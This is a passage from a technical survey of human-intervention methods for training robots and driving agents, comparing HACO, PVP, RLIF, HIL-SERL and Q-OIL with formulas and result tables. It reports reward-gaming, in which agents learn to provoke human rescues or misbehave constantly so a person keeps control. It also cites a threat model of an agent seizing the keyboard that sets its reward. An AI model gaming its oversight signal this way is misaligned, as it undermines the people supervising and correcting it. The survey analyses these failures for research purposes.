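Here s_t is the current state, s_{t−k} is the state k steps earlier, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of intervening after poor progress and after adequate progress. The best fit to the human data had k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, this gate responds more to lost progress than to a simple pause. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a robot 50 steps from its goal would have to end up about 80 steps away within nine steps to count as making poor progress, which might happen if it dropped an object.

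The formula predicts individual interventions poorly. On new data, it predicted 61% of the interventions that occurred, but only 17.5% of those it predicted took place. A rule based on bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11% respectively.

The formula was much better at predicting which learning algorithms would work. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. Simulated mentors that used the formula produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0). That makes the formula useful for comparing algorithms without recruiting people each time, although six algorithms is a small test.

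The corrections were often poor. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. "Better" here means faster, since Q* measures only how soon the expert could finish, so a person who moved the arm slowly to avoid hitting something would score badly.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, start from a different account of why people intervene. In their model, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

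P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a_mentor) − expected Q(s, a_robot) − c)

Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) = 84%, and c is the effort of intervening. If c = 1, a person intervenes with probability 84% when their own action is better by 2, and with probability 50% when it is better by 1. Higher stakes make intervention more likely in this model. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter, where a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

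In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, MILE predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. But it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people also judge how things have been going. The two accounts may be compatible, because MILE depends on what the person expects the robot to do, and people have reason to expect another mistake from a robot that has just lost progress on its task. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead measured the quality of the robot's actual action, which the person may not have foreseen.

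Interventions prompted by poor progress may teach an agent to be efficient more than careful. In the corridor, a mentor who steps in for this reason would correct a robot that wandered back and forth far from the stairwell, but might not correct one that hurried along the stairwell's edge. The problem is worse for methods that also learn from the absence of intervention. MILE treats that absence as a sign that the robot's action was good enough, so the robot could learn that the edge is a good route.

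The study doesn't show that people would ignore a stairwell, because its tasks rewarded only success and had no separate penalty for damage. Teegavarapu and colleagues also report that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If participants were instructed to do this, the instructions may partly explain the result. Either way, a designer who wants mentors to be cautious should tell them so. The mentors in the Atari experiments allowed poor play and blocked only catastrophes. The corridor robot's mentor could similarly be told to ignore delays and stop any move toward the stairwell.

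### Dangers the mentor does not recognise

Even an attentive mentor with good instructions can stop only what they recognise as dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people avoid some disasters only because the actions leading to them are too complicated to stumble upon. We could trust such a person to act safely, but they might not recognise the same disaster developing if an agent took those actions.

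Cohen and Hutter worry, for example, that an agent whose reward is a number someone types at a keyboard could get more reward by taking over the keyboard than by doing its job. A mentor doing that job would have no reason to attempt a takeover, and might see the agent's early steps toward one as harmless.

Cohen and Hutter therefore rely on what the mentor would do, which doesn't require spotting bad plans. Their agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts. An unfamiliar plan that scores 0.9 in two models and 0 in a third would rank below a familiar plan that scores 0.5 in all three.

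An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it needs a way to learn from the mentor. At each step, it picks one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin. The mentor demonstrates its ordinary behaviour without having to evaluate the agent's plan.

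The opposite objection is that an agent that asks for help must be able to detect when it lacks knowledge. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This assumption is mild if the set of models is large enough, but then the calculations become impractical. Practical gates use substitutes that need less computation, and these failed in the examples above. Several networks gave similar outputs while a car was heading into danger, and MixUCB's linear models did not fit the medical images.

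### A gate for the corridor robot

The corridor is a good case for a human gate. The stairwell is visible, the danger is one step away, and a mentor can block that step without understanding a complicated plan. In the earlier example of 1,000 random choices beside the stairwell, a mentor who caught 99% of dangerous moves would miss 2.5 falls on average. If the robot instead had to ask for help and failed to do so on 10% of its visits, there would be 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 25 falls on average, even if the mentor's answers were always right. To match the watching mentor, the robot would have to ask on 99% of its visits, but a new robot has not yet learned that this cell is dangerous.

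The mentor should watch from the start and block every move into the stairwell. The robot can also ask for help in unfamiliar places, which covers hazards the mentor has not noticed. Kelly and colleagues describe an older method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, that lets either the agent or the mentor start an intervention. They object that requests from the agent bring back the frequent switching that makes people drive badly. The switching matters less in the corridor, where the mentor chooses a single move and doesn't have to steer.

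The mentor can stop watching once the robot's requests for help have proved reliable. To test this, the software can record whether the robot would have asked for help before each dangerous move the mentor blocks. If it would have asked in 299 independent cases in a row, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The robot's policy and surroundings must then stay much the same, because a change in either could create dangers that the test did not include.

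If the robot moves too fast for anyone to react, it needs a barrier or an automatic blocker before training starts. Having the robot ask for help only after it gets stuck, as in Xie and colleagues' method, suits mishaps that someone can undo, such as a wheel caught on a doormat.

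## Learning from takeovers without a reward function

A takeover gives the agent safe actions to copy and shows which action the mentor rejected and when. HG-DAgger uses only the mentor's actions. Several later methods also learn from the rejected action or the timing, and none of them needs a reward function.

Learning without a reward function is useful because rewards are hard to write. A driving reward has to capture how well a car overtakes, yields, brakes in emergencies and negotiates with other cars, all in a single number per step. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of reinforcement learning experts in which 92% designed rewards by trial and error and 89% thought their own reward was suboptimal.

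### How HACO scores actions

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person supervised a simulated car and took the wheel when necessary. During a takeover, the paper's method, HACO, records both what the person did and what the agent would have done. The second record was missing from the corridor example, where the mentor silently replaced each step to the right and the critic's score for that step was only a guess.

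HACO's critic learns from two terms. The first applies only during takeovers:

loss = Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_mentor)

Minimizing the loss raises the critic's score for the mentor's action and lowers its score for the agent's. If the critic assigns 0.5 to the agent's swerve and 0.2 to the mentor's braking, the loss is 0.3, and updates reduce it until braking scores higher. Further updates can keep widening the gap, because this loss term doesn't limit it.

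Takeovers label only the states in which they happen. The second term spreads those scores to other states. It is the ordinary critic update with the reward removed, and it moves the score of each action toward this target:

target = γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α log π_agent(a′ | s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action drawn from the agent's policy in that state, and α is a weight. Without a reward, an action's score depends entirely on what it leads to.

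The bonus −log π keeps the agent exploring. It is 0 for an action the agent is certain to take, 0.69 for one it takes half the time, and 4.6 for one it takes 1% of the time. Its average over the agent's choices is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose any action. Without this bonus, the agent might rarely reach the states where the mentor's actions have high scores, and then those scores would not spread. The mentor still takes over when exploration becomes dangerous, which limits how much the agent can vary its driving.

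### Agents that provoke takeovers

With these two terms alone, the agent can learn to get itself rescued. The first term gives high scores to the mentor's actions, which occur only where the agent was in trouble. The second passes part of each score back to the agent's actions that led there. In the corridor, the mentor's step forward beside the stairwell would get a high score, making the robot more likely to head for that cell. Li and colleagues explain that the critic scores what the agent and mentor achieve together. A car that drives at the edge of the road and is always rescued therefore scores well.

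HACO therefore charges the agent for takeovers. The cost depends on how far the agent's action differs from the mentor's:

C = 1 − cos(a_agent, a_mentor)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, and the cosine compares the directions of the two pairs. Suppose the agent's action is (1, 0) and the mentor's is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the cost is 0.2. Opposite actions, such as full left and full right, have a cosine of −1 and a cost of 2. The formula ignores the size of the actions, so the cost is 0 when the agent applies full throttle and the mentor takes over to apply a tenth of it.

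The agent receives a penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because the action it proposed at that step made the mentor intervene. After that, the mentor is in control and the agent's proposals have no effect. If the agent were penalized at every step, a long takeover would bring a larger total penalty than a short one, even when the original mistake was the same.

A second critic, Q_int, estimates the total discounted cost of future takeovers:

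Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · Q_int(s′, a′)

The policy then learns to maximise Q(s, a) − α log π_agent(a | s) − Q_int(s, a). Because Q_int accounts for future takeovers, it also penalises the earlier actions that lead to them, which offsets the policy's incentive to enter dangerous situations.

A flat penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but people react late. A car might swerve, and by the time the mentor grabs the wheel, the agent may already be steering back. A flat penalty would punish this recovery, while the cosine penalty would be almost zero because the agent and mentor are steering the same way.

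Li and colleagues tested both parts of this design by removing them. The full method completed 83% of its unassisted test drives. Without any penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight toward the road boundary and completed none. With the flat penalty, it also completed none, because it learned to stay where it started, which gave the mentor little to correct. They ran some of these tests only once, but a drop from 83% to zero is too large to dismiss as noise.

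Success also depended on how the mentor intervened, falling to 40% when the mentor stepped in less often and drove for longer each time. Frequent short takeovers gave the agent more information about which of its actions were wrong.

### HACO's driving results

The main experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 50 road scenes for training and 50 different ones for testing. Obstacles included traffic, cones and warning triangles. Training took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, and a person was in control for 8,316 of those steps.

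Li and colleagues compared HACO with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, which received a reward for progress and a penalty for each collision. They also compared it with a version of SAC that used a separate constraint to limit collisions. The other methods they tested were HG-DAgger, a similar method called IWR that gives extra weight to the mentor's corrections, and plain imitation of an hour of recorded driving.

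| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Unassisted success | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| SAC with penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC with constraint | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| PPO with penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 69% | 3.41 |
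| Imitation of recordings | 36,000 recorded | none | 1% | 1.00 |

HACO had about 90 times fewer training collisions than SAC with a penalty, mostly because it needed 33 times fewer steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had about 1.0 collision and SAC had 2.8. SAC's average includes the long period after the agent had learned to drive, so the mentor probably prevented more collisions than these rates suggest. Even so, HACO's training was safe in large part because the agent learned quickly.

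The finished policy was no safer than SAC's. Both averaged about 0.75 collisions per test drive, compared with 0.16 for the human driver. Takeovers reduced accidents during training, the first of safe reinforcement learning's two aims, but did not improve on ordinary training in the second, a safe finished policy.

HACO also learned to drive timidly, going slowly and yielding often at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing down. In CARLA, another simulator, HACO trained for ten minutes in one town and completed 35% of its drives in a second town. PPO reached the same success rate after 500,000 steps, while HACO took 8,000.

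### Adding the traffic behind

A car can avoid collisions by braking hard and often, but this disrupts the traffic behind it. Huang and colleagues describe the human as a mentor to the AI, like a driving instructor, and treat other road users as a second source of feedback. Their method, HAIM-DRL, keeps HACO's scores and takeover cost and adds a disturbance cost.

To calculate that penalty, the software simulates the cars behind using a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front. It compares their current average speed with their predicted average speed over a short period if the agent continues its current action. The penalty applies only when the agent's acceleration first crosses a threshold, so gentle adjustments aren't penalized. A third critic estimates the total future disturbance, and the policy learns to keep it low.

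The published formula is 1 − exp(−(predicted speed − current speed)). As written, this cost is negative when the cars behind slow down, which would reward the agent for holding them up. The paper's explanation describes a cost that grows with the disturbance, so the formula may contain a sign error.

One driver with seven years of experience trained both systems in MetaDrive, three times each. HAIM-DRL completed 85% of its test drives and HACO 83%. Training collisions were almost equal, at 29.8 for HAIM-DRL and 30.1 for HACO. HAIM-DRL needed the driver for 7,759 steps and HACO for 8,369. With so few runs, that 7% difference could be chance.

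The clearer gain was in traffic flow. HACO's disturbance rate was 0.038. Huang and colleagues give two figures for HAIM-DRL, 0.0023 in the main results and 0.023 in a later table, but their text describes a rate of about 0.02, which supports the second. If 0.023 is correct, HAIM-DRL's rate was about 40% lower than HACO's. Removing the disturbance cost from HAIM-DRL raised the rate to 0.035 and left success unchanged, so the new term affected little besides traffic flow. In one example drive, the HACO car stopped three times and the HAIM-DRL car stopped only once, at a roundabout where it had to yield.

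Huang and colleagues also repeated the test of removing the takeover cost. The car again drove toward the boundary, and success fell to 2%.

### Treating the takeover as the penalty

HACO and HAIM-DRL assume that the mentor's actions are worth copying. But a driver who brakes hard just before a collision shows that something went wrong, and a good driver would have avoided the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns from the decision to intervene and doesn't require the correction to be good. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns from all the data, including the steps the mentor controlled.

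This reverses the incentive that led HACO's agent to seek takeovers when they carried no penalty. The agent earns more total reward when the mentor intervenes less, and the critic spreads each penalty back to the actions that led to it.

The method depends on people stepping in at informative moments. In the simulations, a mentor intervened with a high probability, such as 95%, when this condition held, and otherwise with a low one, such as 5%:

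Q_judge(s, a_mentor) > Q_judge(s, a_agent) + δ

Q_judge represents the mentor's judgement of actions, and δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the mentor reacts. The mentor's judgement can be much better than their driving. Luo and colleagues prove that, under this model, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible value V* is at most:

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_mentor) + δε / (1 − γ)

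V_judge is the value of the policy the mentor has in mind when judging, V_mentor is the value of what the mentor actually does, and ε, which is at most 1, measures how often the learned policy differs from them. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the mentor's judgement reflects a policy worth 95, and the mentor's own actions are worth 60. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and ε = 1, the last term is 2, so the learned policy is worth at least 93. DAgger copies the mentor's actions, so its corresponding guarantee is only 58.

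The simulated results fit this account. On a scale where an expert scores 100, mentors who scored about 15 at making a one-legged robot hop trained an RLIF agent that scored 108. HG-DAgger scored 25 with the same mentors. On a walking task with mentors who scored about 20, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. RLIF's advantage disappeared with strong mentors who intervened often. A version of HG-DAgger in which a strong mentor intervened at random on 85% of steps scored 113 on the walking task, slightly above RLIF's 109.

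Much of the information in the interventions came from their timing. When interventions came at random, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 on a task that involved turning a pen in a robotic hand, but only from 109 to 91 on the hopping task. Scores also fell when Luo and colleagues made the mentor's judgement less accurate. The simulated mentors were unusual in that they were poor at the task but often excellent at judging it.

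Real mentors differ from this model, since they seem to respond more to lost progress than to single bad actions. RLIF can tolerate some delay because the critic passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. It succeeded in every test after 20 minutes of training, including resets and computing time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

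The corridor robot's mentor was told to ignore delays and stop only moves into the stairwell. With that mentor, a robot that never moves earns a perfect score of 0 under RLIF's reward. RLIF therefore needs either a mentor who also steps in for lack of progress or another source of information about the task.

### Fixed labels in PVP

Proxy value propagation, or PVP, is the method behind the driving experiments of Peng and colleagues in which a person presses a button to take over. It first appeared in 2023. PVP replaces HACO's unlimited gap with fixed targets. During a takeover, the critic learns to score the mentor's action +1 and the rejected action −1:

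loss = (Q(s, a_mentor) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

The ordinary update, without a reward, then spreads these labels to other states. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state where the best action scores 1 has a target of 0.99, and one that leads there ten steps later ends up at about 0.90.

PVP's labels set the score of a rejected action directly, without needing to know which state would have followed it. Giving the mentor's actions a reward of +1 and the rejected actions −1 would not work the same way, because the critic needs the next state to learn from a reward. The mentor prevented the rejected action, so its next state is unknown, and trying the action to find out could cause the accident. That leaves only the +1 for steps under human control. When Peng and colleagues tried this reward, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving.

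PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers, so in principle the agent can still be drawn toward dangerous states. In the corridor, stepping forward beside the stairwell scores +1, and 0.99 of that value passes back to the move into that cell. The robot learns what to do beside the stairwell but gets no reason to keep away from it. In practice, PVP needed less human control than HACO in MetaDrive, so its agents were not simply relying on takeovers.

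Two practical changes in PVP also helped. Its agent always takes its top-scoring action, whereas HACO's chose actions partly at random, and the people supervising such agents found the jittery driving tiring and hard to correct. PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, however rare they have become. Without this balance, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, because the mentor's demonstrations of this were short and made up little of the data.

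In MetaDrive with keyboard control, PVP completed 86% of its test drives after 40,000 training steps, with a person in control for 37% of those steps. The success rate fell to 22% when Peng and colleagues stopped the labels from spreading to other states. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP learned to drive a route in 16 minutes, with only 1,200 steps of human control.

HACO did badly in the same MetaDrive comparison. It completed 14% of its drives, compared with 83% in its original study, even though people controlled the car for 48% of training. In CARLA, it completed 40% and PVP completed 73%. The two methods share several authors, so unfamiliarity with HACO probably doesn't explain the results. One difference is that HACO's original driver used a steering wheel rather than a keyboard. Huang and colleagues also used a wheel and reproduced the 83%. A key press is a cruder signal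 than a turn of the wheel, and HACO's open-ended loss can keep raising the scores of extreme actions. No one has tested whether this explains the gap, but the results suggest that HACO is more sensitive to its set-up than the original study implied.

PVP's safety record was mixed. It had 77 collisions during training, fewer than HACO's 130 in the same comparison but more than HG-DAgger's 56. After training, the car still had 0.9 collisions per test drive. Peng and colleagues also assume that the mentor is always attentive and always demonstrates good actions, and they found that poor demonstrations damage learning. RLIF assumes less, since it can learn from a mentor who drives clumsily but intervenes at the right times.

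### Fifteen minutes on a real robot

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applies PVP to real robots. Its version, PVP4Real, adds a term that trains the policy to copy the mentor's actions directly. This keeps the policy close to behaviour the mentor has shown, while the agent still learns from the critic which actions to avoid.

Each robot's policy trained from scratch, without a simulator or reward, for 2,000 steps at five steps per second, which is about seven minutes of supervision. Training finished within 15 minutes, including computing and hardware delays.

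A wheeled delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. It had to pass obstacles and walking people, and stop when someone stepped in front of it. The researchers compared its policy with one trained to imitate about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and ran 20 trials of each skill.

| Corridor task | Imitation only | PVP4Real |
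|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

The imitating robot often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. Recorded demonstrations rarely include such positions, because a competent person doesn't get into them. If the robot drives itself during training, it will get into them, and the mentor can then show it how to get out.

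In a second task, the delivery robot and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person from about four metres away. This time, other software located the person in the camera image. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that were absent from its training. The robot trained by imitation failed every sharp turn. The delivery robot was less reliable, succeeding 80% of the time on left-hand curves and 85% of the time when the person suddenly stopped.

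These are good results for seven minutes of supervision, but they do not establish safety around people. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. With a walking person, the success rate was 90%, so two of the 20 trials ended in a collision or with the robot stuck. The real-robot trials also compared PVP4Real only with imitation. The comparison with HACO and PVP took place in MetaDrive, with a trained program as the mentor. PVP4Real completed more drives there than HACO and needed fewer interventions than either HACO or PVP.

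### Later comparisons

RLIF and HACO have also been compared with newer methods. RLIF completed fewer test drives than AGSA in the earlier comparison with student drivers, perhaps partly because the added control delays made the timing of takeovers, which RLIF learns from, less precise. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared HACO with a method that combines human feedback with physics-based driving models. The human mentors had either at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator or less than one, and the newer method learned well even from the beginners.

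PVP leaves the mentor to guess where the car is heading, and each correction applies only to the current state, so the agent may repeat the mistake a moment later. PVP's successors address these problems. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, display the path the car would follow if it continued its current action. When the mentor steps in, the software trains the policy to prefer the mentor's action to the agent's in each of the next L states along that path, on the assumption that the mentor's action would be better there too.

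One takeover can therefore teach the agent about dangerous states it never entered. If L is too small, the agent learns about few of these states, and if it is too large, some of the labels are wrong. For example, steering left may be right when a parked car is ahead, but doing so ten steps later could take the agent's car into oncoming traffic. In three test environments, the method learned much faster than PVP.

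The mentor in that method still has to watch. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead use a PVP-style critic as a gate that decides when the agent asks for help. They reverse the labels, so the mentor's action scores −1 and an agent's action that differs clearly from it scores +1. A high score predicts that a person would step in, and the agent asks for help when the score passes a threshold. As the agent acts more like the mentor, its scores fall and it asks less often. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. A person must still supervise the first few drives, because the gate needs takeovers to learn from.

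## Using takeovers to guide exploration toward a task reward

HACO, PVP and RLIF learn without a task reward, so the agent can learn about its goal only from the mentor. Many robot tasks have a clear end state, such as a plug in its socket, which makes it easy to define a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But an untrained agent almost never receives the reward of 1. If the far end of the corridor is ten cells away and the robot picks among its four moves at random, it will go straight there about once in a million attempts (1 in 4^10). If the mentor drives it to within two cells of the end and returns control, the chance rises to 1 in 16.

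Takeovers therefore change where the robot explores. Once the robot has reached the goal from nearby cells, the critic gives those cells a high value, and the mentor can hand back control farther from the goal. An off-policy critic can also learn from the mentor's own steps, even when the mentor steers the robot all the way to the goal.

### Two buffers in HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms from camera images. Before training, a person steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the reward. The person also records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations.

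During training, the robot acts by itself while the person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The system keeps two replay buffers. The RL buffer stores every step of training. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations and adds the steps the person controls. Each update draws half its examples from each buffer.

Suppose the mentor has controlled 1,000 of the first 10,000 training steps. If we ignore the recorded demonstrations, the RL buffer holds all 10,000 steps and the demonstration buffer holds the mentor's 1,000. Each mentor step is then used in training 11 times as often as each robot step, and mentor steps make up 55% of an average update.

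HIL-SERL uses the steps where the human takes over as experience from which the critic learns what leads to success, whereas HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy them. The robot can therefore outperform the human who corrects it. Because delayed rewards count for less, training also favors finishing the task faster.

The underlying learning algorithm is RLPD, which was designed to combine earlier data with new experience and comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023). RLPD provides the equal split between buffers and a safeguard against runaway scores in the critic. The critic updates an action's score using its score for the next action the policy would choose, which may be one nobody has tried. A neural network can greatly overestimate that score, and if later updates build on the error, the scores can keep growing.

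RLPD uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so that no score can exceed the overall size of the weights in the last layer. An untried action is then unlikely to score much higher than the actions in the data. RLPD also trains a large group of critics and makes many updates for each step of experience, which saves time on a real robot. None of this discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, so something else has to protect against dangerous ones.

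### What corrections added

The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, assembling a car dashboard with two arms, and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. On each of 12 individual tasks, the finished policy succeeded in all 100 test runs. Policies that learned only by imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate, in most cases with the same number of training episodes and a similar number of interventions. They also took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4.

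Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the value of live corrections by removing them on three tasks and supplying 200 demonstrations instead.

| Task | HIL-SERL | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% | 29% |
| Assembling a dashboard | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% | 46% |

With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every test on all three tasks. Corrections made the most difference to the dashboard task, which requires constant small adjustments, and none to the flip, which is mostly one quick movement. The researchers used 30 demonstrations and no corrections to teach the robot another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because correcting the robot mid-whip would have been impractical. *SERL* (2024), the system's predecessor, relied on demonstrations throughout.

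The policy also improved faster when the mentor made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot through long stretches to success, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable. The overestimates probably arise because the critic assigns high values to positions from which only the mentor could have succeeded.

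The study measured success, speed and intervention rate, but did not count accidents. The intervention rate fell to zero by the end of training. A low-level controller limited the robot's contact forces during exploration, so the mentor was not its only protection. The assembled computer booted up, which is some evidence that the robot handled the parts gently. The surroundings also varied little during the tests. Even in those conditions, 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

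### Corrections for a large pretrained model

Corrections can also improve a robot that already does most of a task well. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

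For each new task, the researchers collect a batch of attempts and record which ones succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The researchers label an action "positive" if the progress after it compares well enough with that prediction, and "negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the actions and their labels. When it later runs with the label fixed at "positive", it tends to produce actions like those labeled "positive" in training.

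The mentor's corrections always get the positive label. The rest of the episode, including the mistake that led to the takeover, can stay in the data with whatever labels it receives. Amin and colleagues note that labeling every correction positive is reasonable if experts always correct well. Corrections in the eight-person study of interventions were often poor, although Physical Intelligence's expert operators may do better.

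In their account, corrections repair large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have found alone. The robot refines the rest through its own practice, because taking over is disruptive and even an expert can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed that way.

For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions, and the number of boxes completed per hour doubled. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised output by 50%. The researchers did not run the same task with and without interventions, so it is unclear from these results how much the interventions contributed. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.

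Amin and colleagues measured success rate and output per hour. In the espresso tests, dropping a part of the coffee machine or spilling coffee counted as a failure, so the success rate reflects some accidents. They do not report how many accidents happened during training.

### Why a bonus for takeovers needs two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded from the eight-person study that robots should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Mentors make mistakes, and they may also have a different solution in mind, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot has learned to grip it from the right. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus b to the reward for each step the mentor controls. This makes the robot more likely to try the mentor's actions, but the task reward still determines whether it keeps using them.

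Q-OIL has two critics, which move their scores toward these targets:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

bonus critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, and the bonus b applies only if the mentor chose the action. The policy learns to choose actions that the bonus critic scores highly. Both critics use the task critic to value the next state, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps.

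For example, suppose b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the corridor robot has never reached the far end, so it has earned no task reward. It moves to the cell beside the stairwell, where the mentor takes over for one step and drives it forward. A single critic that included the bonus would score the forward step at 0.5. Once the robot's policy chose the forward step, the move into the cell would score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

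| Move | Single critic | Bonus critic | Task critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves to the cell beside the stairwell | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentor moves it forward from there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robot keeps to the far side of the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single critic rewards the robot for getting into dangerous situations, much as HACO did without its takeover penalty. With two critics, the robot still learns that stepping forward is worth trying when it is beside the stairwell, but it gains nothing by going to the stairwell in the first place.

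Longer takeovers make the problem worse because a single critic would add up the bonuses from every step. With Q-OIL's usual settings of b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, fifty steps of human control would be worth about 0.99, almost as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task. With separate critics, the bonuses don't add up and the hint stays weak. A robot 50 steps from its goal would choose the mentor's action only if it added no more than about four steps.

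Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the difference in a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every cell the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, values rose steadily toward the goal and the agent reached it. In simulated robot tasks, they varied b from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable with two critics but fell at high values of b with a single critic.

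Training also weakly encourages the policy to imitate the mentor's actions directly. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to lose its influence as takeovers become rarer and make up a shrinking share of the training data. This may take a long time, because the buffer holds a million steps. The runs on the single real arm lasted at most 10,000 steps, so no takeover dropped out of the buffer during them.

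Separating the critics removes the reward for getting into trouble but does not penalize it. If the shortest route to the far end passes beside the stairwell, the task critic can still assign that route a higher value than longer ones.

### Q-OIL with people and real robots

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, with four training runs per method on each task. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other.

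On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. It also completed 90% more tasks per 1,000 steps on average.

The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. They left the large model unchanged and trained a small policy to adjust its movements. One task was to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. The other was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The strongest competing method, which combined the task reward with imitation of corrections, is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

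| Measure | Q-OIL | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly, full task (30 tests) | 50% | 0% |
| Bag assembly, takeovers in training | 17 | 36 |
| Bag assembly, steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Coffee pouring, full task (10 tests) | 70% | 30% |
| Coffee pouring, steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bag assembly result is too large to be explained by chance in the tests, but the paper appears to describe one training run per method, and a second run might have gone differently. The coffee result is weaker because, with only ten tests each, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. Takeovers in bag assembly fell by more than half, while the time under human control fell by only 28%, so takeovers were probably longer on average.

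Teegavarapu and colleagues measured success, speed and human effort, but not accidents. On the single arm, software kept the robot's movements inside a safe box, whatever the policy or the mentor did. The supervisor stepped in when the robot was likely to fail, got stuck or stopped making progress. The results therefore suggest that the bonus lets a robot finish its task with less human help, but they don't show whether it makes training or the finished policy safer.

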